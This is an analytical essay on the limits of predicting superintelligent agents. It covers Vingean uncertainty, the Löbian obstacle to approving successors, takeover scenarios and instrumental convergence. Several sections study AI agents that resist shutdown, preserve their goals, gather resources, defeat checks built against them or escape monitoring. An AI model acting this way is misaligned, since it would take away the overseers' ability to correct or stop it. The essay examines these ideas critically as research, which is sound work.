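A person can act like a contrary program by doing the opposite of whatever he is told he will do. The usual answer is to keep the forecast secret from him. *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (Scriven, 1965) describes a person who can work out the forecast himself, so secrecy isn't enough.

Suppose the man is choosing between two cafés, one worth 5 to him and the other worth 3, and proving the forecaster wrong is worth another 10. This meets Scriven's condition that proving her wrong must be worth more than the difference between the best and worst options, which here is 2. The man also knows everything the forecaster knows and has time to work out what follows from it. If her information implied that he would go to one café, he would realise this and go to the other, so her information would have implied something false. She therefore cannot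 reach a correct forecast by reasoning from it.

The man could also make himself hard to predict by tossing a coin, but she would still be right half the time. When he duplicates her reasoning, she is always wrong. Reversing her first conclusion doesn't help her, because he duplicates whatever conclusion she ends with.

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, Lewis and Richardson (1966) found that this argument assumes both the forecaster and the man can finish their calculations. To predict him, she must work out what he will calculate, including his attempt to duplicate her calculation. He must likewise work through her attempt to predict him. The more calculation one does, the more the other needs, and there may be no amounts that let both finish. If only she finishes, she predicts him correctly, but if she can't finish, she has to guess.

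So for any such man there could be a forecaster with enough computing power to predict him, and for any forecaster there could be a man with enough to escape prediction. It doesn't follow that one man could escape every possible forecaster, which is what Scriven needs. Lewis and Richardson also consider a man who can always calculate for as long as he needs. If the forecaster were equally unlimited, neither would ever finish, and Lewis and Richardson deny that endless calculation is possible even in principle.

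Their reply makes the limit on prediction depend on which side has more resources, so it is no longer absolute. A superintelligence would usually have the advantage over people, but it would also have to want to be unpredictable. Few agents would give up much just to be surprising, and a chess program that is trying to win will not give away its queen to prove a spectator wrong. Surprise is more useful in a conflict, as in Scriven's examples of cards, business, love and war. Even there, the agent can only vary its behaviour among options that serve its other goals about equally well, or where the benefit of surprise makes up for the loss.

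Defeating an announced forecast takes no intelligence. Ismael (2016), in *The Paradox of Predictability*, remarks that most people would see nothing to stop them from making a policy of defying any forecast they are told. A lamp could follow the same policy if it had a sensor that turned it on when the forecast on a card was "off" and turned it off when the forecast was "on".

### Forecasts that come true after publication

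Most people don't react to forecasts by doing the exact opposite. In 1954 the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately the social scientist Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it.

Suppose a pollster publishes a forecast that a candidate will win a share *p* of the vote. Some voters like to back a winner, so the candidate's actual share is 0.3 + 0.5*p*. If the pollster publishes 50%, the candidate gets 55%. If she publishes 70%, the candidate gets 65%. To be right, she needs a forecast that equals its own result:

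*p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, so 0.5*p* = 0.3 and *p* = 0.6.

If she publishes 60%, the candidate gets 30% + 30% = 60%.

Such a forecast exists whenever the reaction is continuous, meaning that a small change in the forecast never makes the result jump. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the gap between result and forecast must be zero somewhere. This is true even if voters prefer the underdog. If the share is 0.9 − 0.5*p*, publishing 60% still yields 60%.

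Scriven's man escapes because his reaction jumps from one café to the other, with nothing in between. Scriven replies that publishing a probability instead would not help the forecaster, because the man can falsify a stated frequency just as easily. If the forecast is that he will choose certain options 30% of the time, he can choose them 70% of the time.

The theorem shows that a correct forecast exists, but the pollster needs to know how people will react to it to find it. Several forecasts may also be correct, and her choice between them then helps decide the election. Similar feedback could affect forecasts about AI, since developers train models on texts that include predictions of what AI will do.

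### Which of these limits are special to superintelligence

None of these results depends on the agent being intelligent. The contrary programs are a few lines long, and rule 110 is simpler than a pocket calculator. The limits also apply to forecasts made by a superintelligence. Fox argues that any machine that obeys the known laws of physics can compute only what an ordinary computer could, given enough time and memory. A superintelligence therefore couldn't solve the halting problem either, and it couldn't predict what some programs written by humans would do.

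Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, claims that general AI differs from narrow AI because a general system must be able to carry out any computation and rewrite its own code. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that the safety of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though deciding it may take an unmanageable amount of work. But each rewrite produces a new system, and no procedure can determine, for every system, whether it will still be safe after the next rewrite. Adding a second AI as a supervisor doesn't solve the problem, because the same question applies to the supervisor.

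These points also apply to ordinary computers. A laptop can carry out any computation if it has enough memory, and it regularly installs new versions of its own software. The proof about rewriting also uses Rice's theorem, so it too concerns every possible system. It doesn't rule out a system that adopts a rewrite only if the new version has been proved safe. Gumbau Mezquita considers such restrictions a sacrifice of generality, and this rule would block some safe improvements.

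People already live with these limits. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that nobody can prove that opening an app on a phone won't set off a chain of events that launches nuclear missiles, yet people open apps all day. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, conclude from their survey that impossibility theorems of this logical type rule out only 100% guarantees. Alfonseca and colleagues doubt that the same practical confidence would be justified for a superintelligence. They may be right, but the reason would be that people have long experience with phones and none with superintelligence, not anything in computability theory.

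Some of the limits do become more serious when the predictor has fewer resources than the system it is predicting. Pérez-Acle proves that a checker that is always right about programs with a given amount of memory needs nearly as much memory itself. People with small computers therefore can't expect to have a checker that is always right about what a much larger computer might do.

Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs to see how often this difficulty arises by chance. About 1.6% were unsafe, meaning they performed the forbidden action. Among the longest programs, an 8-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe ones and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed none, whatever the program's length. But programs written to defeat a particular test did so every time, unless the test ran for the whole time limit. Random programs are a poor model of an AI system, but the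 contrast suggests that checking is much harder when someone is trying to defeat the check. Whether a superintelligence would try depends on its goals, which these theorems don't address.

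## Predicting the outcome without predicting the moves

A forecaster who knows an agent's goal can sometimes predict the outcome of its actions without being able to predict the actions themselves. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a visitor whose friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. At each junction the visitor doesn't know which way the car will go, but he is confident it will reach the airport. He would be just as confident if his friend lived across town and took a different route.

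People usually predict by starting from the present and working forwards, as astronomers do with the planets. The visitor can predict that he will reach the airport without knowing where the journey starts, as long as he knows that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there and knows the city.

As people come to think a program is smarter, they become less confident about its exact actions and more confident about the final outcome. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* names this state of mind after Vinge.

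### A strong player and a random one

Arbital illustrates the idea with an imaginary chess program called RandomBlue. In every position, a woman writes down how likely she thinks Deep Blue is to make each legal move. RandomBlue then picks its move at random, using her probabilities. Her forecast of the next move is therefore the same for both programs, yet she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue.

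This is possible because Deep Blue's choice depends on facts about the position that she can't see. Suppose that giving away the queen wins in one position out of 100, and that she can't tell which. Deep Blue makes the sacrifice only when it works, so she gives the move a probability of 1%. RandomBlue then gives away its queen 1% of the time, whatever the position. If Deep Blue gives up its queen, she should be almost certain that she is about to lose. If RandomBlue does, the sacrifice still has only a 1 in 100 chance of working, so she can expect an easy win.

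A forecaster with unlimited computing power could work out which sacrifices succeed, so she would know Deep Blue's move in advance. Vingean uncertainty exists only for forecasters who can't do all the calculations.

RandomBlue's defeat is predictable too, but that prediction follows from the probabilities of its moves. If it has a 5% chance of a serious blunder on each move, it has an 87% chance of making at least one in forty moves. Nobody could predict which of two RandomBlues would win a game between them.

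Some readers thought predicting a result without its steps was nothing special. One reader in the discussion thread *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence* pointed out that nobody can predict a single coin toss, but a long series will come up heads about half the time. Readers of the original post mentioned a pinball, which bounces unpredictably and ends up in the hole, and a thermostat, which keeps a room at 20°C although nobody knows when the heating will come on.

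The coin and the pinball are like RandomBlue, because the probabilities of the steps are enough to work out the result. The thermostat is a better objection. It varies its actions to reach a fixed result, as the driver does, but it isn't intelligent. So outcome-level prediction requires only a system that corrects for disturbances. Intelligence increases the range of disturbances a system can correct for. If the windows are open in January and the heater is too weak, a thermostat can't keep the room warm, whereas a person would close the windows.

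### How large an advantage is needed

Chess ratings give a measure of how predictable the result is. The Elo formula for the stronger player's expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>−gap/400</sup>),

where the gap is the difference between the two ratings, a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. If the gap is 400, the power of ten is 10<sup>−1</sup> = 0.1, and the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91. If the gap is 800, it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99.

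| Rating gap | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 100 | 0.64 |
| 200 | 0.76 |
| 400 | 0.91 |
| 800 | 0.99 |

An expected score counts a draw as half a win, so it isn't quite a probability of winning. A player who scores 0.91 per game over 100 games might have 91 wins and 9 losses, or 82 wins and 18 draws. But the formula can be used without knowing the moves. Someone too weak to tell Kasparov's moves from those of an ordinary grandmaster would guess the same move for both. She can still test her belief that Kasparov is better, because it means she expects him to win.

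The ratings come from past games, and a superintelligence has played none against humanity. Anyone who claims it would have the equivalent of an 800-point advantage needs other evidence.

Even a large advantage in skill may not be enough if the stronger side starts with a handicap. In chess, a king and queen can force checkmate against a lone king in ten moves at most. A beginner who has learned the standard method may need a few more moves but should still win from almost any position, however intelligent the opponent is.

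Luck also hides skill, especially over short periods. A card player who wins 51% of hands has about a 58% chance of winning most of 101 hands, and about a 98% chance of winning most of 10,001. A forecaster can rely on a small advantage only if it has many chances to add up. A single conflict might not provide them, although a long one with thousands of small decisions could.

In chaotic systems, tiny errors grow very quickly. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about ten doublings, or twenty days. An agent that wants rain on a particular day next year, and can only watch, is hardly more likely to get it than anyone else. It may do much better if it can intervene. A reader's comment on Understanding AI gives the example of fusion reactors, where the plasma is extremely chaotic and would otherwise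 disperse within milliseconds. Control systems that aren't very smart can hold it in place because they react so quickly.

### When nobody knows the goal or the rules

Everyone knows what chess players are trying to achieve because the rules define it. Outside games, a forecaster may know that an agent is very capable without knowing what it wants. She can then predict only that it will get what it wants, which is compatible with any outcome. If a car ends up at a supermarket, for example, the driver has succeeded if he wanted groceries but failed if he was trying to reach a hospital.

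In the 1998 symposium on Vinge's idea, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would have the values its creators gave it, unless they made a serious mistake. A forecaster could therefore narrow down its goals by listing the values that the most influential people are likely to hold when someone builds it. For each value, some arrangement of matter would realise it most fully, and Bostrom expected the world to settle into one of these arrangements. He called this the track hypothesis.

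He admitted that people might know the value and still not know what the world would look like. For example, it could be very hard to calculate which physical structures would contain the most pleasure. Similarly, in chess, someone can predict that Kasparov will win without knowing much about where the pieces will end up. The hypothesis also depends on the creators managing to give the machine the values they intended, which many later writers doubt.

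Arbital suggests looking at the results an agent has brought about so far. If a simple description fits most of them, it may describe the agent's goal, and similar results are likely in future. Some forecasts might also be possible without knowing the final goal, if agents with many different goals would want the same things along the way.

Open rules favour the more capable side because they remove the limit on useful skill that lets people draw at tic-tac-toe. But in the outside world, neither side has to lose. An agent might get what it wants by bargaining or by going somewhere else.

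There may also be several superintelligences with conflicting goals. For two equal players the Elo formula gives an expected score of 0.5, so knowing that both are brilliant doesn't help to predict the winner. Bostrom thought that competition would still make some of their behaviour predictable from economic rationality. Suppose several agents sell computing power. An agent that charges far more than its costs will lose customers to the others, so a forecaster can expect prices to stay fairly close to costs without knowing what the agents want the money for. This prediction may not hold if the agents collude, or if there is only one superintelligence, as Bostrom suspected there might be.

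### Easy and hard calls

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), make the distinction between predictable outcomes and unpredictable details central to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They consider it a "hard call" to say when someone will build a superintelligence or how it would fight humanity. They consider it an "easy call" that it would win such a fight, and that everyone will die if anyone builds one with anything like current techniques.

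In *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, Quirk quotes two of the book's illustrations. Nobody knows which lottery numbers you will choose or which will come up, but you will almost certainly lose. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will go in a glass of hot water, but the ice will melt.

These forecasts are easy for a different reason from the forecast that Kasparov will win. In a lottery with six numbers out of 49, only one of 13,983,816 equally likely combinations wins the jackpot, so a ticket will almost certainly miss it without anyone steering towards that result. Random moves would almost never beat a grandmaster, but Kasparov wins because he steers the game towards a win.

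The book's argument uses both kinds of reasoning. It treats an AI's goals rather like a lottery draw. According to a passage quoted in *Book Review*, those goals are practically impossible to predict and "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". It then treats the AI like Kasparov, as an agent that will get what it wants even though nobody can predict how.

Only the second step relies on Vingean uncertainty. The first requires some idea of how likely different goals are. We know the odds in a lottery because its organisers make every combination equally likely, but nobody has comparable odds for the goals that training produces, and developers try to influence those goals. If even one in ten of the likely results of training left room for people, human extinction would no longer be an easy prediction.

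Most reviewers question the book's certainty. *Book Review* agrees with its main claim but would insert "probably" before "dies". Quirk thinks the comparison with melting ice makes the prediction sound as certain as a natural law. Quirk accepts that a superintelligence could defeat humanity, but is less convinced that it would choose to. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects that the book offers thought experiments where it needs evidence.

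In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) asks how hard it is to give an AI the intended goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superintelligence. Kraus reports that Yudkowsky once told the journalist Kevin Roose that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI. If that requires all three questions to turn out badly, each must do so with a probability of about 99.8%, given the ones before it. If each probability is 90% instead, the chance that all three turn out badly is 73%. That would still be terrible, and Kraus agrees that even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high, but it is much less certain than the prediction that ice will melt.

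Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power. Companies could protect their models against theft, laboratories could make it harder to start a pandemic, and cheaper AI systems could monitor the more capable ones for signs of malice. These measures are like handicaps on the stronger player in chess. They might be enough against a slightly superhuman system, but it's much less clear whether they would stop one that can find ways around them.

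The book also tells a detailed story in which an AI called Sable takes over the world. Kraus finds some of its assumptions unrealistic, such as that Sable starts a plague lasting for years without anyone ever suspecting an AI. This criticism is only weak evidence against the book's main claim, because the details of such a story are hard to predict.

Easy calls can also fail. Quirk lists forecasts that the book describes as easy, including that the flight attendant Vesna Vulović would die when her plane crashed in 1972. She survived, and Yudkowsky and Soares mention her as a reason for hope. Shariatmadari (2025), in *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, recalls that Yudkowsky once expected nanotechnology to destroy humanity "no later than 2010". By the book's standard, this was a hard call because it named a date. Shariatmadari adds that someone who has repeatedly predicted doom can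 still be right.

### What no agent can do

Some predictions don't require knowing an agent's goals, because they concern things no agent can do. At the 1998 symposium, Nielsen proposed that forecasters could at least start by ruling out some futures.

One of Nielsen's examples of a limit on a superintelligence comes from relativity, in which a signal that travelled faster than light could also be used to send messages into the past. Physicists have strong reasons to think this impossible. Another example is the no-cloning theorem of 1982, which shows that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. The proof used only facts about quantum mechanics that physicists had known since the 1920s, so people can discover new limits on a superintelligence by working out the consequences of existing theories. Nielsen also mentioned that no ordinary computer can efficiently find the output of a huge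 circuit from a short description of it.

If two people encrypt a message with a random key that is as long as the message, and use the key only once, the encrypted text fits every possible message of that length equally well. Even a superintelligence couldn't recover the original from the encrypted text alone. But it could steal the key or talk someone into revealing it, so the prediction that it will fail to read the message holds only if the key stays secret.

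In his best-known example from 1998, Bostrom predicted that a superintelligence would start colonising space in all directions at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. At half the speed of light, the colonised region would be a sphere with a radius of 500 light years after a thousand years, and each doubling of the time would multiply its volume by eight. Physics sets a maximum size for the sphere at any time, but the prediction also depends on the claim that the superintelligence would have a reason to expand.

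One objection is that human physics may be incomplete. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to use technology that people "didn't understand was allowed by the rules", and compare humanity to the Aztecs facing guns. Physicists have been surprised before. In the 19th century they did not know that atomic nuclei contained so much usable energy.

However, new theories have usually left well-tested predictions almost intact. For a car at 30 metres per second, relativity corrects Newton's formula for momentum by about five parts in a million billion. So it is fairly safe to predict that no agent will break a well-tested law under the conditions in which people have tested it. It is much less safe to call something impossible because nobody knows how to do it. The Aztecs didn't know how to make guns, but no law of nature ruled guns out. Mathematical theorems don't depend on physics,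 but applying them to a machine does, because someone has to show that the machine meets their assumptions.

### Approving a smarter successor

Like a human forecaster, an agent that wants to build a smarter version of itself can't work out everything its successor will do. If it could, it would already be as smart as the successor. MIRI researchers call reasoning about a successor under this limitation Vingean reflection. According to Arbital, the agent must approve the design without knowing the successor's exact observations, thoughts or actions. It can try to prove a general statement, such as "for every action the successor might take, if it takes that action, nobody will be harmed".

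The standard theory of rational choice is little help here, because it assumes an agent that knows all the logical consequences of its beliefs. Benja Fallenstein and Soares therefore study agents that use formal proofs, in a report announced in MIRI's *New report* (2015). They don't expect real agents to rely entirely on proofs, but they consider this the best formal model available of abstract reasoning about a successor.

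*Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014) describes such an agent in detail. It has a safe default action, such as doing nothing, and a clever component that it doesn't fully trust. This component may suggest another action, but must supply a proof that the action's expected value is at least as high as the default's. The agent checks the proof and takes the suggested action only if the proof is valid. Otherwise it takes the default.

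Now suppose the agent is considering a successor with the same design and an equally good default. It would like to conclude, without knowing any of the successor's actions, that the successor will always do at least as well as its default. The argument would be that the successor will either take its default action or have a proof that another action is at least as good, and that whatever it has proved is true.

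The difficulty is the step from "proved" to "true". If both use the same system of axioms, T, the agent must prove within T that whatever T proves is true. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that a system like T can prove "if T proves S, then S is true" only for statements S that it can already prove. One way to see why is to use Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency:

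1. Suppose T proves "if T proves S, then S is true".
2. Add the assumption that S is false, and call the larger system T*. Within T*, it follows that T doesn't prove S.
3. If adding "S is false" led to a contradiction, T would prove S. Since T* proves that T doesn't prove S, it also proves that T* is consistent.
4. By Gödel's theorem, T* must then be inconsistent.
5. So "S is false" does contradict T, which means that T proves S.

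This is the Löbian obstacle. If T contained the general trust that the agent needs, it would also prove that every possible action, even a disastrous one, is at least as good as the default. If T is an ordinary, trusted system, the argument fails, and the agent can't use it to approve even an obviously safe rewrite. The obstacle arises even when the successor is an exact copy of the agent, so it doesn't depend on the successor being smarter.

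Too much trust causes trouble even without formal proofs. In what Fallenstein and Soares call the procrastination paradox, an agent's only goal is that someone presses a certain button, no matter when. The agent reasons that if it waits, its later self will either press the button or have found a good argument that the button will get pressed anyway. So it waits. Its later self reasons the same way, and nobody ever presses the button. An agent with ordinary axioms can't justify waiting, so it presses the button.

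The simplest way round the obstacle uses a series of systems, each able to prove that the one below it is trustworthy. An agent that starts with the seventh system above the ordinary axioms can approve a successor that uses the sixth, and so on, but this allows only seven rewrites. A better solution allows endless rewrites if the agent trusts its successors' proofs only of certain statements. These include statements that some checkable condition holds at every time, such as "up to time *t*, the AI does not destroy the world". That covers much of what people want to know, provided someone can define the condition precisely.

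Later work has made limited progress. According to Fallenstein and Soares, a method that replaces proof with probabilities still runs into almost the same procrastination paradox. *Embedded Agency* (2019) notes that the results apply only to limited kinds of agent, such as those that aim for a good enough outcome rather than the best one. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) presents two logics of knowledge and belief that avoid the obstacle. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) still says that the obstacle rules out full certification of a successor, and that probabilistic methods only partly get round it.

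*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) gives a working example in which a program can modify the rules by which it runs, but only if it supplies a proof that the Lean proof checker accepts. The proof must show that the change adds something new without altering any existing result. For example, the program may make the previously meaningless expression (2 3 4) multiply its numbers and yield 24, while 1 + 2 still equals 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result.

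An AI model could propose such changes without anyone having to trust it. The proofs concern particular changes, and people trust Lean's core for separate reasons, so the program doesn't have to prove that its own reasoning is sound. But "existing results stay the same" is far easier to define than "nobody will be harmed". If the condition is only a rough substitute for what people want, a proof that the successor meets it may be of little use. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) describes how a system's real performance can decline because such a substitute differs from the true objective, even if the system's goals never change.

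An agent that can't establish what its successor would do might decide not to build one. Salib (2026), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that people's usual reasons for fearing more capable AI also apply to an AI considering self-improvement, so self-improvement is less likely than most people assume. The argument assumes that the AI cares what happens after its replacement takes over. An AI that expects a rival to build something smarter first might take the risk anyway.

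## Predicting intermediate aims when the final goal is unknown

An AI with almost any goal could refuse to build a successor because the successor might not share that goal. Someone who expects it to refuse is predicting an instrumental goal without knowing the final one. Much of the detailed speculation about superintelligence takes this form, and Bostrom's 2012 paper contains the best-known defence of it.

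### Three routes to a prediction

Bostrom lists three ways to work out what a superintelligent agent would want. One is to consider what its designers want, as in his 1998 track hypothesis. This works only if the forecaster knows who the designers will be, and if the designers give the agent the goal they intend and keep it fixed.

A superintelligence may also be predictable if it inherits its motives from a human. If engineers make a digital mind by copying a particular person's brain in great detail, it may have that person's motives and may keep some of them after being enhanced to superintelligence. Bostrom warns that either the copying or the enhancement could corrupt the motives.

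The last way to predict an agent's behaviour doesn't require knowing anything about that particular agent. Some things are useful for almost any goal, so an agent that reasons well about how to achieve its goals will probably want them. Bostrom thinks this method works better for more intelligent agents, because they are more likely to notice what would help them. It works only if such things exist and the agent judges that their benefits outweigh their drawbacks.

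### Why orthogonality seems to make prediction harder

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent could discover what is morally right and still not want to do it. If David Hume was correct, beliefs never move anyone to act without some desire. Even if Hume was wrong, an agent's existing desires might outweigh its moral beliefs. Bostrom also separates intelligence from rationality in a fuller sense. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. Parfit considered this irrational, but such a man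 could still be a brilliant planner.

The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely they are. If it is true, a forecaster can't infer from an agent's intelligence that it will be kind or curious, but she may still have other grounds for thinking some goals more likely than others. Similarly, parents can give a baby almost any name, but it is safe to predict that few will choose Xerxes this year.

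### What almost any agent would want

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that advanced AI systems would have "basic drives", by which he meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Bostrom avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge that the agent feels and might resist. His instrumental convergence thesis is that certain intermediate aims would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He discusses five: survival, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources.

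An agent with a goal for the future can usually do more to achieve it if it survives, so it can have a reason to survive even if it doesn't value its own life for its own sake. Bostrom adds that a program that can copy itself may have little reason to preserve one particular copy, as long as something with the same goals survives.

He therefore considers preserving goals more basic than survival for such agents. If an agent that wants to make paperclips comes to want something else, it will probably make fewer paperclips, so it has a reason now to prevent the change. There are exceptions here too. An agent might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others verify this, so that they trust it enough to make deals. It might want to become more compassionate, or drop part of a goal that takes up a lot of memory and will hardly ever matter. People also change their own goals on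 purpose, for example by having a child whom they expect to love.

Better thinking isn't always worth the resources it takes, either. Bostrom mentions the sea squirt, whose larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain.

Bostrom argues that a superintelligence without rivals would have reason to keep collecting resources even after it had enough to run comfortably, because advanced technology could turn matter and energy into almost anything. Once an agent can build a spacecraft that copies itself, launching a single one could be enough to settle a large part of the observable universe. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant resources to build computers and defences for it. These uses are a motive for the expansion into space that Bostrom predicted in 1998. The motive disappears if the agent lacks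 the technology or if competitors already hold everything within reach. Bostrom also admits that an agent unsure whether other superintelligences exist would face strategic questions that nobody fully understands.

### Useful to have and worth pursuing

Bostrom infers what an agent will probably do from what would help it. Gallow objects in *Instrumental Divergence* that this doesn't follow. A billion dollars would help most people with their aims, but few try to become billionaires, because it would take too much of their time and they would probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get such things with few drawbacks. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so these people are already assuming something about its desires. This answer is only partly right, because an agent's skill also affects how long an attempt takes and how often it fails,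 whatever the agent wants.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that an agent can have several goals at once. Money is useful for almost anything, but most people wouldn't rob a bank even if they could get away with it, because they also care about fairness and other people. Thorstad adds that the case for an AI catastrophe requires agents that want enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Very few people want that much power, even though most want a salary.

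### A case with four end states

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) states the idea mathematically. In a small example, an agent can let someone shut it down, which leads to one end state, or stay on and then choose one of three others. We don't know how much the agent values each end state, so we draw the four values independently from the same distribution, for example as random numbers between 0 and 1. The agent then heads for the end state with the highest value.

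Before the draw, nothing distinguishes the four states, so each has a 1/4 chance of being the best. The agent therefore accepts shutdown with probability 1/4 and stays on with probability 3/4. If staying on led to 99 end states instead of three, the probability of staying on would be 99/100. The agent is likely to stay on because most of the things it might want require it to, even though it has no special wish to survive.

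The result holds for any four different values, not just random numbers between 0 and 1. For example, there are 24 ways to assign the values 4, 3, 2 and 1 to the four states. Shutdown gets the 4 in six of them, and another state gets it in the other 18, which is again three quarters. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. Suppose the futures available after one action include a relabelled copy of those available after another, and the agent can't reach either set in any other way. Then at least as many rearrangements of the values favour the first action as favour the second.

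They also define the power that a state *s* gives an agent:

power(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × the average of [*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in state *s* now, and *V*\*(*s*) is the total reward the agent can collect from now on if it acts perfectly. The number γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight the agent gives to each step relative to the one before. The average is over all the rewards the agent might have. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the current reward, which the agent can no longer influence, and the fraction converts the total into an amount per step. If rewards are drawn at random between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of a single draw. A state that leads to any of three end states, at the agent's choice, has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

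Turner and colleagues infer that agents of this kind would generally stop people from turning them off if they could. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that such agents would gather resources to the detriment of others.

### What the three quarters depends on

The table changes one feature of the small case at a time, using random values between 0 and 1.

| Change | Chance that the agent stays on |
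|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| Staying on costs the agent 0.25 | 50% |
| The agent can't control which of the three end states it gets | 50% |
| The three end states all have the same value for the agent | 50% |
| Shutdown leads to a choice of ten end states instead of one | 23% |

So the result requires that the agent loses little by staying on, can control what happens afterwards, and is patient. Turner and colleagues note that an agent that cares only about the next step ignores later options. If staying on leads first to a corridor with its own random value, such an agent compares only the corridor with shutdown and is equally likely to prefer either.

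The agent in this model also chooses perfectly, whereas real agents make mistakes. Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, therefore consider other ways of making decisions, including random choice and choices that an agent has learned to make. They find it is enough for the agent to be "retargetable", which roughly means that changing its settings can direct it towards different outcomes. If one action can lead to more outcomes than another, more settings will make the agent choose it. Turner has since come to think that focusing on perfect behaviour is misleading in AI safety work.

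The last row of the table is a small version of an objection that Thorstad calls the Dreamland Problem. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it can do things like count sheep. By the same counting argument, most agents would enter this network. Thorstad concludes that either the danger has an easy solution, or a sophisticated agent would see that the harmless states are all much the same, in which case counting states is little help in predicting what it will do.

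The second option is more plausible, but it doesn't defeat the argument completely. If the agent values all ten dream states equally, they count as one state, and its chance of staying on goes back up to 75%. However, it may also be indifferent between the three states that require it to stay on. The chance depends on how many outcomes the agent values differently on each side. An agent with goals for the outside world will probably find more variety there than in Dreamland, but one that only wants to count sheep will not, so the forecaster still needs to know something about the goal.

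### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and assumes for the sake of argument that we should treat its desires as random. Each possible history of the world gets a random value, independent of the others. Every value has the same average and is as likely to be a given amount above it as below it. Gallow proves that, under these assumptions, Sia is as likely to prefer the first of any two plans as the second. He infers that we shouldn't in general think Sia more likely than not to choose survival, cognitive enhancement, new technology or more resources.

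Gallow does find three weaker biases. One is that, with some further assumptions, Sia leans towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with one certain outcome is a single random draw, which could be very high or very low. The value of an act with ten possible outcomes is an average of ten draws, so it is usually middling and rarely the best option on a long list. This bias may count against cognitive enhancement, since Sia can't know in advance what it would choose afterwards. It is unclear whether the bias counts for or against attacking humanity, because people might respond unpredictably.

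Sia also tends to preserve its desires. Suppose it can either keep them and then choose prize *a* or prize *b*, or change them in a way that will make it choose *a*. Two of the three possible histories involve keeping its desires. If the values of all three histories come from the same distribution, Sia keeps its desires with probability 2/3.

The third bias is towards having more choices later. If Sia can take the first of five prizes now or wait for the others, the first is the best only one time in five, so Sia waits with probability 4/5. The reasoning is the same as in the case with four end states, so Gallow and Turner agree about the mathematics. But Gallow denies that wanting more choices amounts to wanting to survive. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying, and face the same choice again if it survives.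 Because only the dangerous option leads to further choices, Sia will probably play.

A reader of an early draft complained that none of Gallow's models includes an action like those on Bostrom's list, which put an agent in a better position to act later. The reader also argued that comparing complete plans answers the wrong question. In the small case, for example, there are four plans, and the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two. But three of the four begin with staying on, so the odds are three to one that the agent's first step is to stay on.

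The reader suggested a model in which the agent makes a million small changes to the world and can use its first move to improve its technology, which makes every later change larger. Any two plans may still be equally attractive, but nearly all the best ones could start with better technology. Gallow replied that two biases would conflict, because an early step that opens up more options also tends to leave more to chance, and that it is hard to say which would be stronger. The reader answered that a model could remove both effects by having no chance events and the same number of actions throughout. That seems right, so Gallow's even odds between plans are not evidence against instrumental convergence. The Russian roulette example still shows that the direction of the effect depends on the decision the agent faces.

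Other readers questioned the assumption that the values of different histories are independent. For example, someone who likes a garden with 100 roses will almost certainly like one with 101. Under goals with this kind of structure, near-copies of a state count for less, which also helps with Dreamland.

### A partial defence

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) responds to the challenge from Gallow and from earlier work by Thorstad. Tarsney measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes it can bring about and the range of probabilities it can give them. If one situation offers everything another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first extends the range in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose it, even at some risk.

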